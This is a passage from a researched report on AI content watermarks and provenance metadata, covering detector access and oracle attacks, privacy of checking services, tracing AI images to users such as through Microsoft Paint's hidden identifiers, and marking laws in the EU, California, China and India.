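Even when a detector is right, the wording of its result can mislead readers in a way that helps an attacker. Simons (2026), in *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all*, writes that a SynthID watermark "almost guarantees that a media file was generated by AI", but Google's site says only that AI likely generated or edited the file. Readers who believe the stronger claim would dismiss a real photograph because of one trivial AI edit.

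### Who should be able to use a detector?

A watermark is of little use to people who can't check for it. Google's *SynthID Detector* announced a detection website in May 2025 for a small group of testers, with a waiting list for journalists, media professionals and researchers. Google's *SynthID Detector onboarding form* later limited access to working journalists and verification professionals with a work email address, and gave security as a reason for its account rules. A member of the public who received a suspicious picture couldn't use the site.

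Google opened the site to everyone in October 2026. Kohli (2026), in *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*, presented it as an easy way to find out whether online content came from AI tools made by Google or its partners. Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID* page says the company first tested the site with journalists and media professionals. According to a report that Rijo cites, people make a million verification requests a day across Google's products.

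The main objection to public watermark detectors is that attackers can use them to check whether each attempt has worked, and so learn how to remove a watermark or forge one on a real photograph. Security researchers call this an oracle attack. Young and colleagues recommend extra safeguards, such as using several watermarks or different keys, before companies open their detectors to the public.

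An attacker could use a detector's numerical score to see whether each attempt came closer to the goal, but would learn much less from a plain yes or no. For detectors that look for signs of AI without relying on a watermark, Young and colleagues recommend hiding the scores, allowing only trusted partners to run checks, and limiting how many they can run.

Google and OpenAI have adopted some of these protections:

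| Service | Who can use it | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Google's detection website | Anyone who signs in | Daily limits, and no bulk checks by software |
| Google's Gemini app | Users of the app | About 10 images, 10 videos and 10 audio files in 24 hours |
| OpenAI's service for developers | Developers, but only approved organisations for text | Strict rate limits, and no repeated queries to defeat a watermark |

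The Gemini figures come from Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio* help page. Limits like these slow attackers down but don't stop them. If an attack needed 1,000 image checks, it would take 100 days with one account at 10 checks a day, but one day with 100 accounts. The limits are a better defence against a hobbyist than against an organised group.

Google also seems to give less detail than it once did. The 2025 version showed testers which areas of an image were most likely to contain the watermark, while the public version reports only whether an image has one. This change gives attackers less feedback, but it also makes it harder for honest users to see when AI changed only a small part of an image.

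On balance, the case for public image detectors is strong as long as the detectors give simple answers and the companies enforce their limits. Keeping a detector secret wouldn't make its watermark permanent, since Young and colleagues cite research that removed watermarks almost perfectly with little loss of quality. Forgery is the greater concern, because the more people trust a public detector, the more an attacker gains by making it identify a real photograph as AI-generated.

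### What the checking service learns

Someone who checks a picture with an online detector usually has to upload the whole file, even if it is unpublished. OpenAI's public checking page also accepts PDFs, so a user could upload an entire confidential report to find out whether AI helped make it.

A request to check a picture can itself reveal information. A service that requires users to sign in can connect the picture to the account of the person who checked it, and the time of the request may show when a newsroom began investigating. If the company that runs the detector also generated the picture, it could compare the upload with its generation log and learn that someone was investigating a particular user's work. Nothing suggests that Google or OpenAI does this, but people who use their tools have to rely on the companies' policies.

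Rijo reports that Google deletes each upload once it returns the result but keeps a "media signature", a kind of fingerprint, for 24 hours. Google could use this record to notice an attacker who uploads many slightly different versions of one picture, although that may not be its purpose. The record could also let Google recognise the same picture if someone else uploaded it within those 24 hours, but this is a much smaller risk than keeping the file.

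OpenAI's position is less clear. In August 2026, its guide contained the sentence that excludes provenance checks from Zero Data Retention. By early November, that sentence was gone, and the guide referred readers to the company's general data controls.

According to OpenAI's page about those controls, the company keeps abuse-monitoring logs, which may contain customers' content, for up to 30 days by default, and longer if the law requires it or to prevent harm. The page lists retention rules for many services, but not for the provenance check. A newsroom with a sensitive file should assume that the August exclusion still applies unless OpenAI confirms otherwise.

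If a manifest is still in the file, a program can check it on the user's own computer, as Anthropic's browser tool does, so the user doesn't have to upload the file. Watermarks are harder to check privately. If a company put its detector on every user's computer, attackers could study it and test as many changes as they liked, with no daily limit. Keeping the detector secret protects the watermark, but it means honest users have to upload their files to check them.

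Recovering a manifest creates a second disclosure. Even if a user's computer could read the identifier, requesting the matching entry from a manifest store would reveal which picture interested the user. Downloading the whole register would avoid this, but the register could be enormous. By May 2026, Google had watermarked more than 100 billion images and videos, according to Rijo. If each had a 136-bit identifier, the identifiers alone would fill about 1.7 terabytes.

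Another option is private information retrieval, a cryptographic technique that lets someone fetch a database entry without revealing which one. It could hide which manifest a user requests from the manifest store, but the user would still need a way to read the watermark without uploading the picture.

Awan and Collomosse built a prototype that uses a zero-knowledge proof to show that the copy's fingerprint is close to the stored one without revealing the stored one. It doesn't protect the person checking, who still has to send the copy's fingerprint. Anyone who has the original picture could use that fingerprint to recognise what the person was checking. The service also has to make a new proof for every request, which took between about 2.3 and 6.3 seconds on a laptop, depending on the fingerprint.

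Private lookup for watermarked files doesn't appear to be in public use. Google and OpenAI don't mention it in their descriptions of their detectors, and both companies' tools require the user to upload the file.

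## Can an output be traced to the person who made it?

A public detector may show that AI made the lighthouse picture, but not who asked for it. Someone with access to the provider's records may be able to find out. A file can lead to its maker by four routes:

| Route | Where the clue is | Who can follow it |
|---|---|---|
| A name | Metadata | Anyone who has the file |
| A job or account identifier | Metadata or watermark | The provider, if it has kept the matching record |
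| A code assigned to one user | Watermark | Anyone with both the decoder and the list of codes |
| A match with the generation log | The time, the prompt or the picture itself | The provider, or someone who obtains its log |

A file may contain a person's name because someone added it deliberately, as with a CAWG identity. IPTC's contributor field, which Riecks describes, also has room for the person's role and an identifier. A name can also end up in a file by accident, as part of a folder path. If the metadata is unsigned, the name may be false.

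The other routes lead to an account, which someone other than its owner may have used. Marshall found API keys in pictures on Discord. If a stranger used one of them to make an abusive image, the provider's records would point to the key's owner.

### Identifiers from Midjourney, Grok and Paint

Midjourney, a commercial image generator, agreed to mark its pictures with the Digital Source Type field, according to IPTC, but that field shows only that AI made the picture. Bushe's *Detect Midjourney Images From Metadata* says that a file's description or comment may contain the prompt, sometimes with a job ID, but that Midjourney hasn't documented a fixed set of fields. This short guide is modest evidence that some files contain job IDs, and it doesn't show that Midjourney can still connect each ID to an account.

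There seems to be no reliable public description of the identifiers in images from Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI. City AM's *Even Claude says AI watermarking is no ‘silver bullet’* reports that xAI was the only major language model developer not to sign the EU's code on marking AI content, but this doesn't reveal what Grok's image files contain.

The evidence about Microsoft Paint is much better. The software engineer Li (2026), in *Microsoft Paint and Photos Embed Server-Issued GUIDs as Invisible Watermarks*, took the program apart and found a hidden identifier in its AI pictures. The process has four steps:

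1. Paint sends the prompt to a Microsoft server for moderation, even when the user's computer will generate the picture.
2. The server returns a revised prompt and a 128-bit identifier.
3. The computer generates the picture, and Paint hides the identifier in the pixels.
4. Paint writes the same identifier into the picture's C2PA manifest.

Turning off Paint's visible Copilot logo doesn't remove the hidden identifier. If Paint can't embed the identifier, it returns an error instead of the picture. Microsoft's Photos app uses the same system, but the news site CyberInsider reports that Photos can return a picture without the watermark.

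The full hidden message consists of a fixed byte, a 128-bit identifier and a checksum that helps a decoder detect misread bits, for a total of 144 bits. Random bits would pass both checks only about once in 65,000 tries. Even then, the identifier would almost certainly not match a real request, because it has about 10^38 possible values. A correctly read identifier is therefore strong evidence of which request produced the watermark, though someone could have copied the watermark onto another picture.

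News reports disagreed about what this means for users. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft Paint and Photos apps add invisible watermark to AI-generated content* presents the watermark as only a way to identify AI images, while Office Watch's *Microsoft AI Images can Carry Your Personal ID Tag* tells readers to treat every such picture as signed with their name "in invisible ink". According to CyberInsider, the identifier appears to change with each picture. A mark that showed only AI involvement would not need to change, so Tom's Hardware understates the risk. Office Watch overstates it, because the identifier contains no name and does not appear to stay the same across a user's pictures.

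A forum post, *Microsoft AI watermarks in Paint and Photos are linked to user IDs*, points out that Microsoft can connect the identifier to a user only if it keeps a record linking the two. Office Watch gives reasons to think it could. Paint's image generator requires a Microsoft account, and Microsoft says it collects user and device identifiers along with prompts to prevent abuse. Paint also sends an identifier from the previous request with each new request, so Microsoft could link a series of prompts. Office Watch wants Microsoft to state how long it keeps the record linking identifiers to users and who can look it up.

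### Giving every account its own code

A provider could instead give each account a permanent code and hide it in everything that account produces. *SoK* (2024), a survey of watermarks for AI-generated content, calls this user attribution. It requires a system that can embed a different message for each person, whereas model attribution needs only one fixed mark per model.

Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Watermark-based Attribution of AI-Generated Content*, tested whether 64-bit codes could trace a picture to the account that made it. Their software reads the code in a picture and compares it with every account's code. If one or more accounts match on at least 90 per cent of the bits, which allows up to six wrong bits, it picks the account with the closest code.

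Users' codes need to be as different as possible. Finding the best code for each new user would take too long, so the researchers used a faster method that finds a good one. With 100,000 users, any two codes differed in at least 14 bits, so a code read from a picture with six wrong bits was still closer to the right user's code than to any other.

The software identified the right account from unedited pictures more than 94 per cent of the time for every user, and at least 98 per cent of the time for all but one user in 1,000. Accuracy began to fall sharply at JPEG quality settings below 40. An attacker with a copy of the decoder could defeat the tracing completely without spoiling the picture.

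The researchers also found almost no false detections, but they tested only 1,000 unmarked pictures. They could easily have missed an error that happens once in 10,000 pictures, and each such error may lead to someone being wrongly accused.

### How many accounts match by chance?

Giving each of a billion accounts its own code takes at least 30 bits, because 2^30 is about 1.07 billion. But with codes this short, nearly every possible code belongs to someone. If the decoder misread one bit, the result would almost always be another user's code, with no sign of the error.

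Longer codes leave most combinations unused, so the software can tolerate some wrong bits. Let *N* be the number of accounts, *n* the length of the code and *t* the number of wrong bits tolerated. If the codes are random, a random string should match this many accounts:

```
expected matches = N × [C(n,0) + C(n,1) + ... + C(n,t)] / 2^n
```

Here C(*n*,*k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* bits are wrong. The table assumes a billion accounts and 64-bit codes. Its middle column also assumes that editing gives each bit a 10 per cent chance of being wrong.

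| Wrong bits tolerated | Edited pictures that still match their maker's code | Accounts that a random string should match |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 37% | 0.0005 |
| 6 | 54% | 0.005 |
| 8 | 81% | 0.3 |
| 10 | 95% | 10 |

Raising the limit from 5 to 10 makes the watermark much more robust, but it multiplies the number of chance matches by about 22,000. If the picture never had a code, choosing the closest account doesn't help, because that account still belongs to an innocent person.

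Even at the strictest limit in the table, a platform that checked a million unmarked pictures should expect about 450 false matches, each of which could lead to a false accusation. A provider can reduce this risk by looking up a code only after a separate test has found its watermark, as SynthID-Image allows.

The formula also averages over all the ways to assign the codes. A real decoder may read similar bits from many ordinary photographs. If one user's code happened to resemble those bits, the software could wrongly identify that user again and again. Dao and colleagues found a similar problem with watermark keys, which performed well on average even though a few performed badly.

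Longer codes make false matches much less likely. With 128 random bits, the software could tolerate 20 wrong ones, and a random string would still have less than a one-in-a-million chance of matching any of the billion accounts. But the extra bits are hard to fit into the picture. When Jiang and colleagues lengthened one watermarking method's code from 64 to 80 bits, average accuracy fell slightly.

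*InvisMark* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes a Microsoft watermark that uses the extra room in high-resolution pictures to hold 256 bits, enough for a 128-bit identifier and 128 bits to correct errors. The paper reports that the decoder still read over 97 per cent of bits correctly after various edits. Paint's manifest lists InvisMark as the watermarking algorithm, although the 144-bit encoder that Li examined may be a different version.

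Text has less room for a code. OpenAI's detector misses some unedited passages even though it checks only whether a watermark is present, not which of a billion codes the text contains. People can also mix text from several accounts. *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (2024) describes a method that can still identify one of them if enough marked text remains. The search compares the recovered code with each user's code in turn. At a million comparisons a second, searching a billion accounts would take about 17 minutes, which is fast enough for a criminal investigation but too slow for checking every post on a platform.

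Forging a watermark that identifies a user can make someone a suspect, which is more dangerous than discrediting a photograph with a forged AI mark. Jiang and colleagues consider such forgery easy for an attacker with full access to the system and difficult for others. In their tests, a known forgery attack that needs no such access failed against several recent watermarks. The attack had worked against methods that add the same pattern to every picture, and a permanent user code would give an attacker many pictures with the same message to study.

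### Anonymous marks and generation logs

Anthropic says that nobody can trace Claude's text watermark to a person, an organisation or a chat, because neither the watermark nor its key contains that information. This is credible, since the method described earlier uses the same key for everyone and leaves no room for a user code. OpenAI tells people who use its checking service not to infer a prompt, an account or a creator from the result, but it doesn't say there that it couldn't find the account itself.

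An anonymous mark can still help an investigator decide which company to ask and which records to search. Suppose an image service makes 8.64 million pictures a day, or 100 a second on average. If the manifest of a lighthouse picture gives the exact second it was made, the investigator can narrow the search from millions of log entries to about 100. Searching the stored prompts for "lighthouse" might then leave only one entry, which would show the account that made the request.

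A checker may still be able to find out when an output was generated after its manifest is lost. The watermark result in OpenAI's checking service also has fields for the generation time and the model. Both are empty in the sample result, but according to the guide, the service fills them in when the information is available.

Text can lead to a log entry more directly. Suppose the police have a threatening letter that they think someone wrote with Claude. Anthropic lists law enforcement among the groups that can apply to use its watermark detector, which is in private preview. If the detector found the watermark, the police could ask Anthropic to search its stored conversations for sentences from the letter. Anthropic's assurance about the watermark and its key doesn't cover what such a search might find. If Anthropic no longer had the conversation, the watermark alone would not identify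 the writer.

The number of people affected depends on how investigators search the log. An exact identifier like Paint's exposes one request, whereas a search by time and subject may expose the prompts of 100 people who have done nothing wrong. If a provider keeps a log anyway, a precise identifier can make a lawful search less intrusive, but it also makes tracing easier for anyone who misuses the log.

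### Abuse and fraud

The strongest reason to trace people is to stop those who harm others. Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (January 2026) reported on the pictures that Grok posted on the social network X over 24 hours. The researcher Genevieve Oh counted about 6,700 an hour that were sexually suggestive or that undressed someone. A label saying that AI made these pictures would have done little to help the people in them.

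A few people can be responsible for many such pictures. Copyleaks' *Follow-Up* describes an X user who made sexualised images of women about 50 times in one day, using screenshots from online meetings and photographs taken in offices. The user tagged one of the women in the posts, and she later deleted her account. Copyleaks could see which account was responsible because the requests were public. If someone had made the pictures privately and posted them under a pseudonym, a victim would have needed an identifier or a log to find out who made them.

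Tracing can also connect several offences. If a fraudster sent different AI-made photographs of a damaged car to five insurers, each insurer might see only one suspicious claim. A shared user code would show that all five pictures came from the same account. More pictures make the identification more reliable. When Jiang and colleagues combined the results from several pictures by the same user, average accuracy rose from 99.8 to almost 100 per cent.

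But tracing works best on people who use a commercial service under their own account. Someone can avoid it by running an open-source model at home, where there may be no provider log. Many of the synthetic sexual images that Cui and colleagues studied on 4chan probably came from the Stable Diffusion family of models, which people can run at home. User codes in commercial services would therefore miss much of the worst material, although they could still stop people who don't know how to avoid them.

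### Dissidents, sources and printer dots

The same records can expose people who need to stay anonymous. Office Watch warns that a picture sent to a news tip line or posted under a pseudonym may contain an identifier, and that government agencies could trace a political image to its maker. Ordinary readers may be unable to identify a dissident who makes a cartoon of a president, but a government could do so if it can force the provider to open its records.

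People may also censor themselves even when nobody is tracing them. If users believe that every picture can be traced to their account, some will avoid political satire or questions about their health. This harm is hard to measure because nobody can count the pictures people decided not to make. It could affect far more people than an actual investigation, since the provider would have to mark everyone's work to find a few offenders.

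Colour laser printers offer a precedent, since many print a pattern of tiny yellow dots on every page. In 2005 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, decoded the dots from one Xerox model and found that they encoded the printer's serial number and the date and time of printing. According to the forum post about Microsoft's watermarks, the practice alarmed privacy advocates when it became known. As with Paint's identifier, outsiders discovered the dots, and the code identifies a person only when combined with other records.

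Those other records can be enough to identify someone without the dots. In 2017 The Intercept, a news website, published a scan of a leaked US intelligence report, and readers found the dots on it. But the FBI's affidavit describes identifying the source, Reality Winner, through other evidence. Government records showed that six people had printed the report, and an audit found that only Winner had emailed The Intercept from her work computer.

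An AI provider can learn more than a printer maker because it receives the prompt and often creates the picture on its own servers, while a printer's manufacturer doesn't normally see what people print. But a printer's dots contain the same serial number on every page, so anyone who can decode them can tell which pages came from one printer. Paint avoids this by using an identifier that changes. A permanent user code would let anyone with the decoder link a person's pictures, even without the list of accounts, just as a phone's unchanging signing key would.

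An identifier that changes with each picture also lets the provider limit how long a picture can be traced, because the identifier can't be linked to a user once the provider deletes its record of who received it. With a permanent code, all of a user's old pictures stay traceable as long as the provider keeps the one entry that links the code to the user's account. Laws may set how long a provider has to keep its records.

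### Who should hold the key?

Jiang and colleagues acknowledge the risk to privacy and suggest that only trusted bodies, such as the provider or an official verification authority, should be able to trace a picture. This would keep out strangers, but a dishonest employee or an abusive government could still misuse the system. Requiring a court order adds an outside check if the courts are independent and the provider can't search the records without an order.

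Cryptography can enforce part of that condition. The provider could encrypt the list that connects identifiers to accounts and split the key among itself, a court and an independent privacy body, so that any two of them would have to cooperate to read it. Adi Shamir published a way to do this in 1979. Software takes the secret key *s*, picks a random number *m*, and gives the three parties these shares:

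```
provider:      s + m
court:         s + 2m
privacy body:  s + 3m
```

If *s* is 7 and *m* is 3, the shares are 10, 13 and 16. The provider and the court can subtract one of their shares from the other to get *m*, which is 3, and then subtract 3 from 10 to recover the key. The provider can't do this alone, because any value of *s* can produce a share of 10 if *m* is chosen to match. Real systems use very large numbers and a form of arithmetic in which no single share reveals anything about the key.

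Ideally, each order would reveal only one account. If the parties rebuilt the key to the whole list, whoever saw it could look up everyone else. The provider could instead encrypt each entry with a different key and split each key separately. The court and the privacy body would need to be independent of each other, since a government that controlled both could recover any key without the provider's help.

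Splitting the key protects only the encrypted list. If the provider also keeps an ordinary log of accounts, prompts and times, an investigator or a thief can search that log instead.

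## What do laws require to be recorded, and what do they keep out?

By December 2026, the EU, California, China and India all required AI providers to mark at least some of what their systems make. None of them requires the user's name in the file. But unlike the EU, California, China and India require an identifier, which could lead to the user if the provider has kept a matching log entry.

| | EU | California | China | India |
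|---|---|---|---|---|
| What must the file contain? | A machine-readable AI mark | Provider, system and version, time, unique identifier | AI label, provider's name or code, content number | A label, plus permanent metadata with a unique identifier where feasible |
| Who can read it? | The public, though providers may limit text detectors to experts | The public, through a free tool that hides personal data | Anyone who opens the metadata, and platforms must check it | Anyone can see or hear the label, but the rules require no public detector |
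| Does it reach the user? | Not by design | Possibly, through the provider's records | Yes, through logs and identity checks | Possibly, through the provider's records |
| Who may remove it? | Signatories' terms must forbid removal of metadata marks | From 2027, large platforms may not knowingly strip system data | Nobody may remove it maliciously | Services may not enable removal |

### The EU's duty to mark

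Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers to mark AI-generated or manipulated images, sound, video and text, and to make the marks detectable. The duty began on 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), providers had until 2 December to adapt systems already on the market. A picture that an older system made in October may therefore lawfully have no mark. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower limit for small companies.

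The duty doesn't cover some of the material that providers find hardest to watermark, including source code. It also doesn't cover grammar corrections or, according to the Guidelines, translations. Claude's watermark can still appear in a translation, so Anthropic marks some text that the EU doesn't require it to mark.

Open-source AI systems have to comply, but separate components, such as a model that others build into a system, don't. Whether ComfyUI has to comply is debatable, because it runs models that users obtain separately.

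In its Guidelines, the European Commission interprets the duty as focusing on how content came about, "not on who created the content". It says providers shouldn't process information about the creator for marking or detection, and should delete any other personal data once detection is finished. The Guidelines aren't binding, but EU data protection law is, and it already requires companies to limit the personal data they use.

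### What the Code of Practice adds

Providers can show that they comply by following the *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026), which independent experts drafted. Signing is voluntary. On 18 November, the European Commission (2026) listed 103 signatories to the section for providers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI.

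The Code requires most files that people can share online to carry an imperceptible watermark and signed, time-stamped metadata recording that AI generated or manipulated the content. IPTC notes that C2PA is the only technology that meets the metadata requirements, although the Code doesn't name it. Plain text has nowhere to store ordinary metadata, so the Code requires only a watermark, and only on texts longer than 200 tokens. Detectors still miss some marked passages of that length.

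The Code also encourages signatories to record the AI system, the company, the time of generation and, if AI changed an existing file, the type of edit. They may add the model and version. This additional metadata should contain no privacy-sensitive or business-sensitive information. If such information is strictly necessary, or the user asks for it, the Code encourages signatories to store it separately from the AI mark. In the lighthouse file, a photographer's name could go in one entry and "AI-generated" in another. IPTC interprets the separate place as a CAWG metadata assertion, a part of the C2PA manifest for information that users or publishers add.

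The separation is sensible but weakly guaranteed, because the Code uses "will" for mandatory measures and "encouraged" for voluntary ones, and it only encourages the separate place. The exclusion of sensitive information is also part of a voluntary measure, which encourages richer metadata, so a user who wanted to enforce the exclusion would have a stronger case under data protection law.

The mandatory timestamp raises a different privacy problem, because an exact time makes it easier to find the user in the provider's log. The Code doesn't specify how precise the time must be.

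### Logs and detectors in the EU

The Code doesn't require a generation log. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026) notes that the first draft required fingerprinting or logging "where necessary", but the final version makes both optional. A signatory that uses either to recognise its outputs may record only the outputs, not the prompts. It must also give users control over what it logs and how long it keeps the data.

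These conditions apply only to logs kept to identify AI content. A provider may keep other logs for billing or to prevent abuse, and those could still show who requested the lighthouse. The Code therefore does more to limit what strangers can learn from a file than what the provider can learn from its own records.

Bontcheva and colleagues also require signatories to offer a detector, usually free, to anyone who might see the content. They may limit text detectors to verified experts, such as regulators, police, journalists and researchers, because text detectors give less reliable results. By 2 February 2027, signatories must also make their watermark detectors work together, so that people don't have to try each company's tool in turn.

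Under the Code, a detection service must delete a submitted file immediately after checking it, though it may briefly keep minimal data, such as traffic logs, for security. OpenAI's general abuse-monitoring logs may keep customers' content for 30 days. If those logs included copies of files that people in the EU had submitted for checking, OpenAI would be breaking its commitment under the Code. The Code also encourages, but does not require, services to accept a derivative of the file that doesn't reveal its contents, which would help a newsroom with an unpublished picture.

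### California's system and personal data

California's AI Transparency Act, Senate Bill 942, took effect on 2 August 2026, after Assembly Bill 853 postponed it from January. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg says it covers publicly accessible AI systems with more than a million monthly visitors or users, and applies to images, video and sound but not text. Each violation carries a penalty of $5,000 a day.

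The act requires a hidden mark that gives the provider's name, the system's name and version, the time and date, and a unique identifier, as far as is feasible and reasonable. The mark can contain these details or link to a permanent web page that lists them. A watermark with a reference number could therefore be enough for the lighthouse picture. The provider must also offer a visible label, but the user can decline it.

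The act distinguishes between two categories of provenance data:

- System provenance data describes the type of device, system or service, or the content's authenticity, and can't reasonably be associated with a particular user.
- Personal provenance data contains personal information, or details of a device, system or service that someone could reasonably associate with a particular user.

The provider's free detection tool must show any system data it finds and hide any personal data. The provider also must not keep personal provenance data from the files people check with the tool.

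It's unclear which category the required identifier belongs in. Suppose an image service gives the lighthouse picture the number 48213 and logs which account received it. The provider can link the number to the account, but a stranger can't. The act doesn't specify whose ability to make that link matters. If the provider's ability is enough, the identifier is personal data that the detection tool must hide, even though the act requires it in the file. If only the public's ability matters, the tool can show the number to everyone, including someone who later obtains the log. A provider could avoid the problem by choosing a random number for each picture and not recording who received it, because the act requires an identifier but not a log.

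The hidden mark must be permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove, as far as technically feasible. A company that licenses its system to others must require them to keep the marking function, and must revoke the licence within 96 hours of learning that a licensee has disabled the function. The act has no general ban on users removing marks from their own files.

From 1 January 2027, Assembly Bill 853 will require large online platforms to look for provenance data that follows widely adopted standards, tell users about it and let them inspect the system provenance data. The platforms covered are social media, file-sharing and mass messaging services and search engines with more than two million monthly users. As far as is technically feasible, they may not knowingly strip system provenance data or digital signatures that follow such standards.

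A platform could therefore delete a photographer's home address and keep the statement that AI made the picture. But if both are in a signed record, deleting the address without a method such as redaction would break the signature that the platform must preserve. Compressing a signed picture causes a similar problem. EU rules are weaker, since the European Commission only encourages platforms to preserve marks.

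From 2027, websites that offer AI systems for download will also be prohibited from knowingly making available a system that doesn't add the required marks. This could bring more open-source image generators under the marking rules, although users could still change the software after downloading it.

### China's metadata fields and logs

China's Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content took effect on 1 September 2025. They require a visible or audible label on content that could mislead the public, and a hidden label in the file's metadata. The accompanying national standard, GB 45438-2025, defines the metadata fields. The lighthouse file might contain this entry (the values are invented):

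```json
{"AIGC": {"Label": "1",
          "ContentProducer": "example-image-service",
          "ProduceID": "a81f-0042",
          "ReservedCode1": "",
          "ContentPropagator": "example-platform",
          "PropagateID": "77c3-9910",
          "ReservedCode2": ""}}
```

"Label" has the value 1 for AI-generated content, 2 for possibly generated content and 3 for suspected cases. "ContentProducer" identifies the AI service, and "ProduceID" is the number that service gives the item. The publishing platform adds its own name or code and another number. The two reserved fields can hold information that protects the record's integrity. If a provider leaves them empty, anyone can change the other values undetected, as with ComfyUI's plain text. The measures encourage watermarks but don't require them.

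Platforms have to check the metadata and tell the public when it identifies AI content. If the metadata contains no label but the user declares that AI made the file, the platform labels it as possibly AI-generated. If there is neither a label nor a declaration but the platform finds other signs of AI, it labels the file as suspected AI content. The "possible" and "suspected" labels are useful when a file has lost its metadata, but a detection error could cause a platform to label a real photograph as suspected AI content.

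The entry doesn't name the user, but the provider's logs can make the user traceable. A user may ask for a file without the visible label, though the hidden label stays in the file. The provider may agree if its user agreement makes that person responsible for labelling, but it must then keep logs, including information about the recipient, for at least six months.

Accepting the visible label doesn't guarantee anonymity either. China's deep synthesis rules, in force since January 2023, separately require services to verify users' real identities and keep logs. The identifier in a file could therefore be traced to a verified person, not just a pseudonymous account.

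Under the 2025 measures, nobody may maliciously delete, alter, forge or hide the labels, or supply tools or services for doing so. Someone who removes a label only to protect their privacy could argue that they didn't act maliciously. That argument would be risky, because the older deep synthesis rules contain a similar ban without the word "maliciously".

### India's permanent identifier

India amended its Information Technology rules for online intermediaries in February 2026, effective 20 February. The amendment covers artificial or altered audio and visual content that appears real and shows a person or event in a way people would probably mistake for the real thing. Routine edits made in good faith are exempt if they don't materially change the content.

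An intermediary that offers tools for making such content must label it prominently, or put a spoken notice before an audio recording. As far as is technically feasible, it must also embed permanent metadata or another suitable record of origin, including a unique identifier. Metadata is hard to make permanent, so strict compliance would probably require a watermark too.

The identifier's stated purpose is to identify the intermediary's "computer resource", meaning the system that made or changed the content. One fixed number for each AI tool could do this without distinguishing between users. A different number for each picture, like the identifier in Microsoft Paint, would also identify the tool but could be traced to a particular request. The rules permit both designs, but the fixed number is much better for privacy.

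The rules deal with the user's identity separately. Intermediaries must warn users that unlawful synthetic content can lead to their identity being disclosed, in accordance with the law, to a victim who complains. A provider could identify the user from its account records even if the file's identifier revealed only the tool.

An intermediary may not let people change, suppress or remove the label, the permanent metadata or the identifier. The ban applies to the service, not directly to the user, so a sharing app with a button that removes all metadata could break the rule, even if the developer added the button to protect people's home addresses. Large social media platforms must also ask uploaders whether their content is synthetic and use technical measures to check the answer.

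### One file for several countries

A global provider may find it cheaper to use one record everywhere than to adapt each file to the user's location. The lighthouse picture would then contain an identifier in the EU too, although neither Article 50 nor the Code requires one. If the provider could connect that identifier to an account, EU data protection law would probably treat it as personal data, at least in the provider's hands, and the provider would need a lawful reason to create and keep the connection. Using a random identifier without recording who received it would reduce this problem, but it wouldn't satisfy China's separate logging rules.

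### Can users remove private details and keep the AI mark?

The EU Code requires signatories to prohibit the intentional removal of metadata marks in their terms or other documentation. Marshall, who found working API keys in pictures on Discord, recommends stripping the metadata before posting. A customer who does this to a file from a signatory's service may delete the signed AI mark along with the private details and break the service's terms.

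The two instructions conflict less often than they seem to. The Code protects marks that show AI's involvement, and a prompt, folder path or API key doesn't serve that purpose. Open-source projects that sign the Code only have to alert users to the practice in their documentation. The leaks Marshall found came from ComfyUI, which is open source, so many of the people with the strongest reason to clean their files may not have accepted any such terms. They could still be bound if a ComfyUI node uses a signatory's paid service.

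The Code's ban is also contractual. A provider might close the account of someone who breaks it, but Article 50 doesn't penalise a private user for deleting a mark. The law firm Slaughter and May (2026) considers it difficult to say who would be liable, and how the law would divide responsibility, even when someone removes the marks from a harmful deepfake.

Removing only some of the metadata can often satisfy both instructions. A program could delete ComfyUI's "prompt" and "workflow" entries from the lighthouse PNG and keep, or add, IPTC's value for AI-generated media. This would remove the keys and notes, and other software could still recognise the picture as AI-made.

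Private details are harder to remove from a signed file. The manifest's hash normally covers the plain metadata as well as the pixels, so deleting an unsigned prompt from a signed PNG makes the manifest invalid even though the picture looks identical. A user who deletes the prompt to protect a secret therefore also damages the AI mark. The editing program would have to sign a new manifest for the cleaned file, preferably including the old one as an ingredient after checking that it contains no private details.

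| Private detail | What removing it does to the AI mark | Does selective removal work? |
|---|---|---|
| API key in plain metadata, with no manifest | Nothing | Yes |
| API key in plain metadata, with a manifest | Makes the manifest invalid | Only if a program signs a new one |
| Prompt in a separate assertion | Can leave the older signature valid | Yes, if the software supports redaction |
| User-linked identifier in a watermark | May destroy the watermark | Usually not |

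The Code allows changes to metadata during legitimate processing in good faith, where a change is necessary to keep the information accurate and functional, and for specific purposes "such as for security audits and research". It doesn't list privacy as an exception. A user could argue that "such as" leaves room for other legitimate purposes, and that deleting an exposed key is itself a security measure. This argument is strong for removing the key but weaker for removing the whole manifest, since the statement that AI made the picture didn't expose the key.

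The strongest argument for removing all of a picture's metadata is that the watermark normally remains, so a detector can still identify the picture as AI-made. But the ban on removing metadata has no exception for files with a working watermark. Such an exception would give users a simple way to protect themselves, though the files would lose their signed history.

Providers can avoid most of the conflict by keeping private details out of the file before they sign it. ComfyUI could likewise offer a "share" button that leaves out the workflow and adds only the value marking the file as AI-generated, while the user keeps a private copy with the full workflow. The EU rules already permit this, and it would be safer than expecting every user to recognise a key in a long block of JSON.

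Selective removal doesn't protect people when the required mark itself can expose them. A dissident may need to hide the identifier in a political cartoon because a government can obtain the provider's log. Deleting only the prompt would leave the identifier in place, but removing the identifier may also remove the evidence that AI made the cartoon. In the WITNESS scenario about footage from a war zone, the name of the editing tool was enough to expose the organisation, so a mark could be dangerous even if it contained no personal data.
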